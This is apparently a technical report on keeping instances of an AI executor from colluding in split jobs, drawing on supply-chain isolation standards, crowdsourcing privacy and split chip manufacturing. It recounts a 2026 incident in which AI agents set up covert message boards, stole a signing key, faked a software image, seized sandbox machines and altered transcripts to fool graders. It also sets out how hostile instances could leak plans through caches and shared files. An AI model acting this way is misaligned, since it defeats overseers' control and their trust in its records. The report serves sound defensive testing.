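Software companies face a similar problem when they build programs, which means turning source code into installable packages. They often rent a service that runs many customers' builds, and an attacker who controls one build may try to tamper with another. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for grading these services. At Build Level 3, currently the highest, a service must isolate builds from each other, even within the same project. The standard has five isolation rules, each with a rough equivalent for a split job.

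| SLSA's rule for builds | Equivalent for a split job |
|---|---|
| A build can't reach the service's own secrets | An instance can't open the orchestrator's copy of the plan |
| Builds that run at the same time can't influence each other | The same for instances |
| A build can't affect the environment of a later one, so each gets a new environment | Each instance gets a new machine and a blank context |
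| A build can't put false entries into a cache that another build uses | An instance's work is the same whether or not it uses the cache |
| The service doesn't let outsiders influence a build remotely unless it records their input | The orchestrator records everything that reaches an instance from outside |

New environments and safe caches are separate rules because neither guarantees the other. An older version of the standard, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, gives an example of each failure. In one, a malicious build replaces a tool on a machine that the next build will use, and starting from a clean machine solves the problem. In the other, a malicious build puts a false entry in a shared cache, and a clean machine doesn't help because the next build fetches the entry itself.

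An operator can borrow these SLSA rules, but they mainly guard against tampering, and a split job also needs secrecy. A cache that contains only genuine files satisfies the caching rule, since every build gets the same result with or without it. But a hostile instance can still learn something from which files are there. OpenAI's agents first noticed each other this way, through ordinary package downloads.

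SLSA also assumes that the build is "well-intentioned" and will cooperate with the service's protections against contamination. It doesn't stop a build from contacting outside services, and lists building without network access only as a possible future requirement. In a split job, both the sending and receiving instances may be trying to communicate, so a service that fully meets Level 3 could still let a message through.

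### A poisoned cache at TanStack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used a shared cache to get malicious code into TanStack, a set of open-source tools for web developers. TanStack's maintainers used GitHub Actions, which normally runs each automated job on a new virtual machine. One job checked changes proposed by outsiders and ran their code with the project's own access rights (SLSA, 2026). The attacker proposed a change whose code left altered software in the shared cache.

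Later, the job that publishes TanStack's official releases loaded its software from the same cache. It had its own clean machine but still ran the attacker's code. That code took a credential from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages under TanStack's name. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), it published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The malware then spread to packages from other publishers.

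SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* adds that the attacker reset the proposed change so it appeared empty, then deleted its branch. A maintainer who cleaned up only what the project's page showed would have left the altered cache in place.

SLSA lists three Level 3 rules that the service broke, and argues that a service meeting them would have blocked this use of the cache. The group is assessing its own standard, but the claim is convincing because one of the rules forbids exactly this use. SLSA also concedes that the standard doesn't cover the faulty checking job that let the attacker in. The malicious packages even carried valid signed records of their origin.

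In June, GitHub restricted less trusted jobs' ability to change a cache that other jobs use. This closes the path from an outsider's code to a release job, but it would do less for a split job, where the orchestrator trusts every instance equally and any of them may be hostile. No instance in a split job should be able to change the cache, even by fetching something new. Instead, the orchestrator can fill it in advance with the packages that the subtasks need.

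The TanStack case involved a human attacker and a release job that was not looking for a message. Two instances of a hostile executor could probably use a shared cache more easily, because one would be looking for what the other had left.

### Running the marker test

The marker test checks whether traces survive in practice. Testers plant a random string in one instance, let the scaffold wipe that instance's state as usual, and see whether another instance can recover the string. A string of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible values, so an instance that produces it must have obtained it rather than guessed it.

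Testers begin by listing every surface. SLSA's questions for assessing build services are a good starting point. They cover which caches a build can reach, who fills them, how the service shares data with a build, and what prevents one build from reading or overwriting another's files. Testers should answer these questions by checking what a running instance can read and write from inside it, because documentation may be out of date. They should also list each copy of a service separately. By 17 June, OpenAI's agents were holding two-way conversations on a second copy of the package store, which testers would have missed if they had inventoried only the first.

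Next, an instance plants a different string on each surface, so that testers can check every surface in one run and see which route a leak took. The planting instance should have the executor's ordinary permissions and try every kind of write those permissions allow. Testers also prepare two control strings. They put one where the next instance is certain to look, such as its own task file, to confirm that the search works. They don't plant the other anywhere, so if it turns up, the test's own records are leaking.

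The scaffold then ends the instance and cleans up as it normally would. A new instance, again with ordinary permissions, searches every surface for the strings. Testers also search with administrator access to check whether any strings survived where the new instance couldn't reach. They should repeat the search after a day and after a week, because some services copy or restore data later. In other runs, the two instances should overlap, since some channels exist only while both are active.

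Testers repeat this until they have enough runs for their claim. With no recoveries, about 300 independent runs support a limit of 1%. The company's results might look like these invented figures:

| Surface | String survived the wipe | New instance recovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Local disk | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Package cache | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Logs | 300 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Task queue | 4 of 300 | 4 of 300 |
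| Model provider's servers | Unknown | 0 of 300 |

The package cache is an open channel, and the company has to fix it before it can claim that instances are stateless. The logs are safe only while instances lack permission to read them. The four strings in the task queue may have come from runs that crashed before the clean-up finished, so the testers should crash some runs on purpose to find out. On these figures alone, the queue's true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The provider's servers are harder to judge, because the strings may still be there even though the new instance couldn't find them.

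The company has to repeat the test after every change to the scaffold, the services it uses, their permissions or the model. OpenAI now warns that several unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap, and it is developing automated tests that run regularly. A system can also appear secure only because nobody has yet tried hard enough. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on the 6th, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

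### What the marker test misses

A clean result covers only the surfaces the testers listed and the ways they tried writing to them. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the package store that its developer didn't know about, and a simple planting program would not have found them. Testers can reduce this gap by having a capable model do the planting and searching, and letting it look for surfaces that aren't on the list. They should do this on a copy of the system with no outside connections.

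The test looks for stored text, so it can miss covert channels such as changes in speed or usage totals. The coin-toss comparison is better at detecting these because testers don't need to know where the signal is.

An instance may also influence a later one without leaving it a message. At TanStack, the release job ran altered software without reading anything. Testers can check for this by running a subtask with the cache full and again with it empty, then comparing the results. SLSA requires identical output, which is reasonable for a build but not for a language model, so testers need to compare many runs under each condition.

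Finally, the test can't show whether an instance is hiding information in work the operator allows it to pass on, and it doesn't cover what the model retains from training.

### Training as a form of memory

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If two instances share an answer and score well as a result, later instances may be more inclined to look for each other. Wiping removes the context γ, but training has changed the policy π, and every new instance starts with that policy.

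OpenAI's report suggests that something like this happened. Agents set up new message boards on 8 July, shortly after the company replaced its package store. OpenAI says the agents' model had trained while the earlier board existed. During training, models had also occasionally used improvised channels when the official collaboration tool was off, and the training reinforced this. OpenAI concludes that this "likely" made it more obvious to the agents that they could use the store as a message board.

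The evidence for a causal link is suggestive but incomplete. The events happened in the right order, and reinforcement is a well-understood way for such a habit to develop. But on 12 May an agent had already thought of leaving a note, when the store had no earlier board to learn from. The agents in July also had impossible tasks, a lot of time and a store they could all write to, which might have led a model without this history to do the same. OpenAI believes the habit began with training on the official tool, so the earlier board may have strengthened it only slightly.

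A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one could reach a shared store during training. They would then put both in identical sandboxes with a new store and count how often instances of each made contact. OpenAI's report describes no such experiment.

No independent party has checked this part of OpenAI's account either. Redwood Research says its investigation with METR did not cover the message boards in training. The Decoder reports that METR had called, the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment, ideally carried out or reviewed by independent researchers.

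If the model did learn something, it was probably a habit rather than a memory of the earlier board. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were often very excited to discover the main board in July, which would be odd if they remembered using one before. Training probably made contact between the agents more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

The operator of a split job should worry about facts an executor learned in training as well as its habits. An executor trained on transcripts of many jobs with the same grading rule might have learned the rule before it received any subtask, which is another reason to draw a new rule for each job.

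Testers can use the marker test here too, by searching the training data for strings they planted in earlier runs. If they find one, the company's transcripts are reaching the model. Asking the model to repeat the string is less reliable, because a model may not be able to recite something it saw only once. Testers can look for learned habits by running the same frozen attack on the model before and after training and comparing the success rates.

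Undoing what a model has learned is much harder than wiping a disk. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack and of models derived from it, and moved the saved copies into restricted storage. The company also had trouble accounting for every version. It had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

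### What wiping costs

OpenAI set up its package store partly for reliability and partly so that sandboxes would not have to contact public sources directly. After the attack, the company removed the store from this research environment and at first blocked all outbound network access there. If an operator removes a shared store but still lets instances install software, they may turn to the public internet, where they can find other places to leave messages.

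Giving each instance its own copy of the store avoids this, but someone has to maintain the copies. SLSA describes a similar approach in which independent groups build the same software on separate equipment. A poisoned cache at one group can't affect the others, but every group has to repeat the work. Even ordinary isolation can require a lot of engineering. *Build*, SLSA's overview of the levels, warns that reaching Level 3 usually means significant changes to an existing build service.

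If the scaffold deletes everything when a run ends, it may also destroy the evidence that instances were in contact. The operator can first copy the data to storage that no instance can read, then wipe the original. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package store when it took the store offline in July.

Instances may also work more slowly or less well without notes from earlier ones, because each has to relearn the same things. The company can measure this by running the job with and without shared notes and comparing quality and time.

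The company can fill the package cache in advance, give each instance its own service account, keep the logs unreadable to instances and clear the queue after crashes. These changes should disrupt the work little, because they remove nothing an instance needs for its subtask. Removing useful notes is more disruptive. If the pooled reader does barely better than a single instance, the main reason left to wipe the notes is to stop the executor from accumulating information over several jobs.

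## Testing randomized task splits

A wiped instance can't remember how the orchestrator divided earlier jobs, but it could still learn a fixed split from published code or from training on old transcripts. It would then know which instance has the piece it lacks and where to look for it. Randomizing the split makes that knowledge useless, but it can also group subtasks that a careful designer would have kept apart.

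### What a designer can randomize

To coordinate in advance, workers need labels that mean the same thing to all of them. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016), a study of how to pay crowd workers to make an effort, gives the example of workers who all receive the same tasks with the same numbers. They can agree to answer −1 to every odd-numbered task and +1 to every even-numbered one, so their answers match without anyone doing the work. Assigning tasks at random and shuffling the task and worker numbers makes such schemes much harder.

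Instances of an executor could use numbers in a similar way, for example by always leaving messages for instance 3 in the file for subtask 7. Shuffling the numbers stops this, but the instances can still identify each other by their work. They could address a message to "whoever lays out the results table", which means the same thing to every instance however the orchestrator numbers the subtasks.

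The orchestrator can also vary where one subtask ends and the next begins. It might give the whole sheet of sample answers to one instance in one job and divide it between two instances in the next. The fragments from each split may reveal different things, so testers have to check every split the orchestrator might use.

Only part of the subtask order can be randomized, because some subtasks depend on others, and a fixed order can be safer. If the executor finishes choosing and editing the questions before the orchestrator hands out any revealing subtask, an instance that works out the grading rule will do so too late to use it. The company should keep that part of the order fixed and shuffle the rest.

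### Dealing twelve subtasks at random

Suppose the orchestrator shuffles the twelve subtasks and assigns three to each of the four instances. The four revealing subtasks can occupy four of the twelve places in 495 equally likely ways. In 81 of these (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), each instance gets exactly one. In the other 83.6% (1 − 81/495), some instance gets at least two, so shuffling usually fails to spread the revealing subtasks evenly.

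If two particular instances have a channel, they hold six subtasks between them. There are 924 possible sets of six, and 28 of them include all four revealing subtasks, so the pair holds all four 3.0% of the time. Three pooled instances hold all four 25.5% of the time (56/220). If a channel could form between any two of the four instances, there are six possible pairs, and the chance that one of them holds all four revealing subtasks is 18.2%.

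The 3.0% chance is for a single job. If the company keeps the same grading rule for 100 jobs and deals the subtasks again each time, the probability that the pair holds all four revealing subtasks in at least one job is 1 − (1 − 28/924)¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The pair doesn't need any memory of earlier jobs, because a single deal can give it all four.

If the company instead dealt once and kept that deal for all 100 jobs, the pair's chance of ever getting a complete set would stay at 3.0%. Under both policies, the pair has a complete set in three jobs out of 100 on average. With a single deal, all these successes fall in a few series of jobs, while dealing again for each job spreads them over nearly every series. Dealing again is therefore much worse when one success reveals a plan that will stay in use. It makes more sense when the company draws a new rule for every job, since each success then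 exposes only one test.

### One revealing subtask for each instance

The designer can exclude the bad deals by having the orchestrator give each instance exactly one revealing subtask and deal the other eight at random. The table compares the two methods. The last four rows show the best possible rates, averaged over all deals.

| | Random deal | One revealing subtask each |
|---|---|---|
| Some instance holds two or more revealing subtasks | 83.6% | Never |
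| A given pair holds all four | 3.0% | Never |
| Three given instances hold all four | 25.5% | Never |
| One instance names the rule | 20% | 19% |
| Two pooled instances name the rule | 33% | 29% |
| Three pooled instances name the rule | 58% | 50% |
| The pooled reader names the rule | 100% | 100% |

The constraint lowers average success rates only slightly, and its main benefit is removing the extreme cases. A pair of instances with no memory of earlier jobs can never be certain of the rule, however often the orchestrator deals. A single instance always has at least four possible rules left, whereas random dealing sometimes leaves it only two.

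To apply the constraint, the designer has to know which subtasks are revealing. If they test each subtask separately, the sheet and the legend reveal nothing, so they mark both as harmless and separate only the results table and the summary template. A given pair then holds all four in 2.2% of deals (1/45), only slightly less than the 3.0% without the constraint. Over 100 deals of the same plan, the pair has about an 89% chance of holding all four at least once.

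The constraint also requires at least as many instances as revealing subtasks, or some instance will have to take two. It helps little if notes survive between jobs. An instance that could read the notes left in its position during earlier jobs would have access to all four pieces within ten jobs about 78% of the time. If the company uses one rule for a whole series of jobs, it should therefore keep each revealing subtask in the same position and shuffle only the harmless ones.

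### Why subtasks leak more than secret shares

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented it in 1979. For example, the company could number its eight grading rules from 0 to 7. To split rule 5 into four shares, it would pick three random numbers from 0 to 7, such as 2, 7 and 1, and choose the fourth so that the total leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. Here the fourth share is 3, which makes the total 13.

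Someone who holds any three of these shares still finds all eight rules equally likely, because each possible value of the missing share gives a different rule. In the twelve-piece job, someone with only the results table can eliminate half the rules.

An executor, by contrast, has to understand a subtask to do it. It can't lay out a results table, for example, if all it receives is the number 7. Researchers have built systems in which a model computes on encrypted text, but *ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) says they require too much computation to be practical for large language models. The company that hosts the model would also have to change its own systems, and an operator renting the model can't make it do that.

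The sheet and its legend already work much like two shares. Designers can sometimes create more pairs like this by replacing meaningful words with codes, but only when an instance can do its subtask, such as tidying columns, without knowing what the codes mean.

One compromise leaves the work readable but disguises the data. *Assuring privacy and reliability in crowdsourcing with coding* (2014) masks sensitive data with random changes, then uses error-correcting codes to recover reliable results from several workers. Its models relate work quality to the cost of a larger crowd and to the privacy left if workers collude. A designer can't expect such a scheme to hide everything the way secret sharing does and still get useful work done cheaply.

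### Splitting sensitive work among people

Companies that crowdsource work have the same problem as the operator of a split job. A crowdsourcing platform breaks work into small tasks that many anonymous people do for a few cents each. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) recommends giving different pieces of a large task to different workers to protect trade secrets, but warns that technical protections like this take much more effort from the company.

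How workers get their tasks greatly affects how much private information leaks. Celis, Reddy and colleagues (2016), in *Assignment Techniques for Crowdsourcing Sensitive Tasks*, measure this leakage under three arrangements. In PUSH, the company assigns the tasks, and the researchers' algorithms leak nothing by this measure. In PULL, workers choose their own tasks, and the researchers can only limit the leakage. Their intermediate arrangement, Tug of War, provably leaks less than PULL, and its leakage doesn't grow with the number of tasks, even when workers collude.

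An orchestrator that hands out subtasks uses PUSH, the favorable case. A team of agents that picked its own work from a shared list would be closer to PULL, and a hostile instance could deliberately choose the revealing subtasks. But Celis and colleagues consider jobs whose small components don't leak private information on their own. The results table is revealing even to an instance that sees nothing else, so no way of assigning the subtasks can eliminate that leak.

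Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers*, try to identify colluding workers before dividing the work. They estimate the true answers from the workers' responses and use those estimates to calculate how likely each pair of workers is to be colluding. They then split the sensitive information among the smallest group of workers that meets a set security requirement.

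This method would probably work badly on copies of a model. Two people who repeatedly give the same wrong answers may well be in contact, but copies can make the same mistakes without communicating. An estimator might therefore flag every pair of instances as suspicious, which would be a fair warning but wouldn't help in choosing among the pairs.

In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014) tested whether an outsider could recruit workers to leak a task. They posted two tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk under different names. One asked people to type out the text in an image. The other sent people to do the first task and, in some versions, asked them to report what they had seen. Each task paid five cents, and 1,140 people took part in the experiments.

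When the recruiting task asked only for confirmation, 73.8% of workers completed it. When it asked for the details of an obviously fake credit card, 62.1% returned them, a drop that was not statistically significant. When the card looked real, 32.8% still returned the details. Lasecki and colleagues couldn't tell why the others refused, but many workers evidently cared whether the request looked harmful.

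When a plan is split among several people, they must all agree to cooperate before they can assemble it. If four workers each held one piece and each independently agreed 32.8% of the time, all four would cooperate in about 1% of cases. Copies of a model are more likely to agree or refuse together, so the chance that all of them cooperate could be close to the chance that a single copy does. People's reluctance to cooperate is therefore weak evidence that splitting a plan among models is safe.

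Lasecki and colleagues conclude that splitting a task protects it from individuals but not from coordinated groups, and that it can spoil work that needs context. They also note that having several workers do the same task improves reliability but exposes the content to more people. If the company had its four instances do every subtask twice, each instance would hold six subtasks and would have a 3.0% chance of holding all four revealing ones without contacting the others.

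### Chips made in two factories

Chip designers also try to hide a plan from a capable manufacturer. In split manufacturing, an advanced factory that the designer doesn't trust makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory then adds the upper layers. The first factory shouldn't be able to copy the chip or tamper with it in a targeted way, because it doesn't know how all the parts connect.

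Design software usually places connected parts close together to save space and power, so an attacker can guess that a loose end connects to the nearest plausible one. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that the first attack of this kind restored an average of 96% of the missing connections in small circuits. In a circuit with about 847,000 gates (basic logic elements), the best of a later group of attacks restored only 5.5%. A job with twelve subtasks is probably more like the small circuits, since there are so few ways to put it together.

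The position of the cut also affects how much an attacker can restore. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on nine other designs that they had laid out with similar tools. On average, it restored 66% of the missing connections when the untrusted factory made three layers of wiring, but only 11% when it made one, because cutting after one layer leaves far more loose wire ends to match. These averages exclude designs on which an older attack ran out of time. On the two largest circuits, the network restored only 19% and 24% even when the factory made three layers.

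The network had no access to the hidden parts of the chips it attacked, so it used patterns learned from other designs. An executor trained on many test plans can exploit their conventions in the same way. Shuffling subtasks among instances doesn't remove those conventions.

Shortly before this attack appeared, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* to change the design before laying it out. They swap some connections at random and let the software arrange the resulting wrong design. The trusted factory then restores the true connections in the upper layers. An existing attack recovered 94% of the connections in unprotected small circuits but none of the swapped ones. Under several earlier defenses, attackers had recovered between 21% and 92%. The swaps made small circuits use 11.5% more power and run about 10% slower, and affected large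 circuits less.

The 0% applies to attacks that rely on the habits the defense breaks. Patnaik and colleagues suggest that an experienced attacker might look for connections that no sensible designer would make, but leave this as an open problem. Li and colleagues also leave attacks on defended layouts for future work, so neither paper shows whether the neural network from Li and colleagues would have done better.

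The company can borrow the idea for its grading rule. The orchestrator tosses a coin for each of the three yes-or-no choices and writes the revealing subtasks to match the coins instead of the real rule. It then corrects the finished work itself, for example by adding or deleting the template's line for deductions. The subtasks reveal only the coin tosses, so even the pooled reader can't guess the real rule more than 12.5% of the time. In effect, this is secret sharing with two shares, the readable work and the corrections the orchestrator keeps. This works only if the orchestrator can make the corrections reliably. An ordinary program can delete a line but probably can't rewrite a set of graded answers.

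Splitting a task doesn't help if the attacker already has the plan. Perez and Pagliarini say that some studies completely defeat the purpose of splitting a chip by giving the attacker the full list of its connections. An executor that learned the grading rule in training is in the same position. Being able to check guesses is nearly as dangerous. Perez and Pagliarini also describe an attack that used a logic solver, with no clues from the layout, to rebuild a working equivalent of a circuit with about 94,000 gates. Li and colleagues mention an attack of this type that used an oracle, a source of correct outputs against which the attacker could test its guesses. An executor that sees its scores may be able to test its guesses in a similar way.

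### Decoy subtasks

If the orchestrator can't correct the work afterwards, it can ask the executor for both versions and discard the unwanted one, which serves as a decoy. Mai and colleagues use decoys to hide a person's request from the company hosting a model. Their software splits the request into smaller questions, creates false versions of each, sends all of them and keeps only the answers to the real ones.

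They calculate what an adversary should conclude from such a mixture. If π(*p*) is how likely the adversary considered request *p* before seeing the set *P*, then afterwards it should consider *p* the real one with probability

π(*p* | *P*) = π(*p*) / Σ π(*p*′)

where the sum covers every request in the set. A decoy that the adversary considers impossible adds nothing to the sum, so it hides nothing. Decoys also can't remove what the adversary already believes. If an executor is 80% sure that the company gives partial credit, then seeing one results table with partial credit and one without leaves it 80% sure.

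A request needs far fewer decoys if it is split first. An adversary that already knows some of the details can discard every decoy that gets them wrong, so hiding an unsplit request requires decoys for every combination of details. Hiding three details among ten options each takes roughly 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, versions of the request. With an ideal split, in which no question contains more than one detail, roughly 10 + 10 + 10, or 30, questions are enough.

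The twelve-piece example needs only three decoys: a second results table, a second summary template, and a second legend that gives the letter codes the opposite meaning. The job grows from twelve subtasks to fifteen, which five instances could do at three each. If the two versions of each piece are equally believable, the pooled reader's best possible success rate falls from 100% to 12.5%, whereas constrained dealing leaves it at 100%.

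Later steps can reveal which versions are decoys. If an instance received only the real table to fill in, it would know which version the company wanted. To prevent this, the orchestrator would have to carry both versions through every step that used them, so a step that depended on all three choices would need eight versions. *SharedRequest* (2026) notes that the overhead of a simple decoy scheme grows in proportion to the number of alternatives, and looks for ways to reduce it.

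Putting the real and false versions in one request can limit the extra work. *PromptPET* (2026) lists them as separate options and asks the model to answer each under its own heading, so a simple program can pick out the real answer without calling a model again. The orchestrator would have to shuffle the options, or an executor could learn that the first one is always real.

Decoys have had mixed results. In their study of research agents that revealed their tasks through the websites they visited, Jeong and colleagues also ran decoy requests alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered one model-judged score for the attacker's guesses by 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale. Five decoys worked best, but the judge still gave the guesses some credit.

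Testers can check decoys much as they check for interference between instances, by showing a judge the real and false versions of a subtask and asking which is real. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports a similar test on disguised web searches, in which four standard classifiers distinguished them from genuine searches with accuracies between 52% and 78%. Testers should use the highest accuracy rather than the average, because a hostile executor would use the best method it had.

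Testers should also count partial recoveries. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) examines systems that divide a model's layers, rather than a task, between a user's computer and a server. In one defense, the user's computer blends its data with a private decoy. Attackers recovered at most 1.5% of documents exactly, but they recovered 83–91% of the tokens.

### Comparing three splits with the same red team

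To find out whether randomizing helps, testers run the company's current fixed split, a random split and a constrained split against the same red team, which must have the same affordances each time. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, exact recovery from the same undefended system ranged from 1.7% to 58.6%, depending on what the attacker could see, what it knew and how hard it tried. If a strong team attacked the fixed split and a weak team attacked the random one, testers could measure a large improvement that came entirely from the difference between the teams.

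A team that practices on one split also learns which subtasks are revealing, which helps it against the next split. The testers should therefore use several teams and give them the splits in different orders. For each split, each team writes one plan before any practice and another after ten practice jobs. The testers freeze both plans and have fresh instances of the executor's model run each plan for 300 jobs, with a new grading rule every time. In each job, the testers choose two of the four instances at random, and a channel joins them.

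Suppose the fixed split gives the table and the template to one instance, the sheet to another and the legend to a third. One team's results might look like these invented figures:

| Split | Best possible rate | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 33% | 22% | 33% |
| Random | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| One revealing subtask each | 29% | 20% | 22% |

Practice clearly helps against the fixed split, where the team learns who has the useful pieces and reaches the best possible rate. The small gains against the other two splits could easily be due to chance. In this case, randomizing protects the company from a team that knows the scheme but not who received which pieces.

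The test is too small to show that the constrained split beats the random one, since distinguishing 29% from 33% would take about 1,900 jobs for each split. The designer can calculate that difference without a red team, so the team is more useful for finding mistakes in the calculation. If the team named the rule in 40% of jobs under the constrained split, well above the 29% ceiling, some subtask on the designer's harmless list would almost certainly be revealing, unless the team had found information outside the subtasks.

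If the company reuses its grading rules, the testers also need to run whole series of jobs. In each series, they keep one rule and one pair of connected instances for 100 jobs, wipe the instances after each job, and accept only the first answer the pair submits. Under random dealing, a pair that waits until it is certain can name the rule in 95% of series. Under the fixed or constrained split, the pair has at best a 50% chance of choosing correctly between two rules. Thirty series per split, or 3,000 jobs, are enough to distinguish these rates, and the instances only have to name the rule, not do the work.

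Finally, separate runs in which the instances do all the work show how each split affects quality. For example, the table and the template should match, and one instance could keep them consistent more easily than two that can't see each other's work. If the constrained split produces more mismatches, the company can have the orchestrator compare the two files before deciding whether the extra secrecy is worth the loss in quality.

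## Testing provenance checks on shared artifacts

Instances usually have to build on each other's work, no matter how the orchestrator assigns the subtasks. In the twelve-piece example, one instance chooses the questions, another removes duplicates and a third checks facts, so they have to pass the question list between them. The operator can't block this exchange without stopping the job, but it can check what the instances pass to each other.

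A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file came to exist. It lets the orchestrator reject a file with a false origin, such as a list that an instance has substituted for the real one. It doesn't detect content beyond what the subtask required, such as a message in a genuine question list. The operator needs other measures for that, and testers have to examine the two problems separately.

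### What the record contains

SLSA designed its record for software builds, but most of the fields have an obvious equivalent in a split job.

| Part of the record | For a software build | For the question list |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digests of the finished files | Digest of the list |
| Maker | The service that ran the build | The scaffold, with the number of the instance |
| Instructions | Settings the customer supplied | The exact subtask prompt |
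| Inputs | Source code and packages the build used | Every file the instance received |
| Time | Start and finish | Start and finish |
| Signature | Made with the service's private key | Made with a key no instance can reach |

A digest is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest, so comparing digests shows whether the file has been altered.

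Using these records for AI agents is fairly new. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), a report on a meeting of software companies, lists applying SLSA to agents among the participants' "new ideas". *PROV-AGENT* (2025) proposes also recording an agent's prompts, responses and decisions, because an error can spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. These additional records would also help an operator trace a message to the instance that wrote it.

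### Following one file through the checks

The question list would go through these steps:

1. The orchestrator saves the subtask prompt and the digest of each input file, then starts the instance.
2. The instance writes the list and finishes. It never handles the record.
3. A recorder, which is a small program outside the instance's machine, copies the list and calculates its digest.
4. The recorder writes a statement that ties the digest to the maker, instructions, inputs and times. It then signs the statement and puts both in what SLSA's *Software attestations* calls an envelope.
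5. Before another instance receives the list, the orchestrator verifies the signature, recalculates the digest, and confirms that it recognizes the type of record and trusts the maker.
6. The orchestrator compares the instructions and inputs with the ones it expected, and rejects the list if anything is missing or unfamiliar.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* supplies the format for the fourth step. It matches files purely by digest and makes their names optional, which is sensible because names are easy to fake. On 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got the package store to save the agent's own software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the image. A job that asked for it by name could have received the fake, whereas one that compared its digest with a reliable record would have rejected it.

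The last step catches a genuine file in the wrong place. In-toto lets a project's owner sign a layout, which lists the steps of a job and what each may use. The in-toto *Layout Creation Example* has a rule that requires the archive under inspection to match the one the packaging step produced. Under a similar rule, the instance that removes duplicates would have to receive exactly the question list produced by the instance that chose the questions.

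But a layout describes the whole job, so an executor that read it would learn much of the hidden plan. A single record also reveals another instance's prompt. Software publishers want people to see these documents, and SLSA recommends publishing records in more than one place. An operator with a plan to hide should instead have the orchestrator check the records and pass only the file to the executor.

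*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) suggests attaching a note to each file in which the agent that made the file lists its evidence and anything it could not verify. This could help agents that cooperate with their operator. But a hostile executor could write anything in the note, and would also gain another place to leave messages.

### Who makes and signs the record

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have the software that runs an agent sign the agent's outputs. The agent doesn't hold the signing key or fill in any of the signed fields. In a test with 30 tasks on one computer, tasks took an average of 813.1 milliseconds with signed evidence and 770.8 without it, a difference of about 42 milliseconds, or 5%. Signing would add almost no time to a subtask that takes several minutes.

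They also examined what happens if someone steals a key. In the simpler designs, when one service delegates work to a new agent run by another, only the service running the agent signs the claim that the delegation happened. A thief with that service's key can therefore forge a delegation. Requiring the delegating service to sign as well prevents this, unless the thief has both keys. In a split job, the orchestrator could sign each assignment and the recorder could sign each result, with the two keys kept on separate machines.

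An agent could realistically steal the recorder's signing key. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents obtained the key that the package store used to sign administrator credentials. If the recorder had kept its key on the same machine, the agents could probably have signed false records too. SLSA's isolation rules already keep such keys out of a build's reach. At Build Level 3, the build service must also generate or verify nearly every provenance field, although it may let the build supply the digests of its own outputs. For a split job, the recorder should calculate those digests too.

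A provenance record can be authentic but incomplete. Even at Level 3, SLSA treats the list of inputs as "best effort", and it doesn't directly record a build's exchanges with caches. An instance could therefore pick up a message from a cache and still have a valid record that doesn't mention it. The operator can narrow this gap by sending all of an instance's requests through a program that logs them.

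Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a record that links an agent's full session logs to the software change it produced. They caution that a valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete or true. A signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record, so their system treats a missing record as a failed check. The paper describes the design but reports no results from using it. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which develops the package store that OpenAI's agents misused.

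### Two accounts of altered transcripts

Most scaffolds already save the agents' transcripts, so an operator might prefer to build its records from them. The 2026 incident gives some reason for caution, but the two main accounts of it differ on how much.

Wijk and colleagues found alterations in 7% of transcripts, or at least 96. These transcripts misrepresented what a tool had done, though all the alterations they saw were small and looked like tests of the technique. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because the model they used to search the transcripts missed some cases. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering.

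OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and logs, but says none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors read a different set of logs from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues doubt this for graders, because they guess that a grader checking the agents' methods would have read transcripts like theirs. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so its assurance about graders is less informative than it sounds. OpenAI may also not have seen the same cases, and neither account is detailed enough to settle the matter.

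They agree that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader, not human reviewers, and that some could edit log files on their own machines but realized that OpenAI's real transcripts were elsewhere. By 13 July, Wijk and colleagues had seen no agent succeed in changing an earlier part of its transcript.

An operator can avoid having to decide who is right by basing its records on what the orchestrator delivered and what the recorder collected, and using the transcript only as supporting evidence. The recorder should also run on separate hardware, because some of OpenAI's agents gained control of the machine running their sandbox.

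### Extra content in a genuine file

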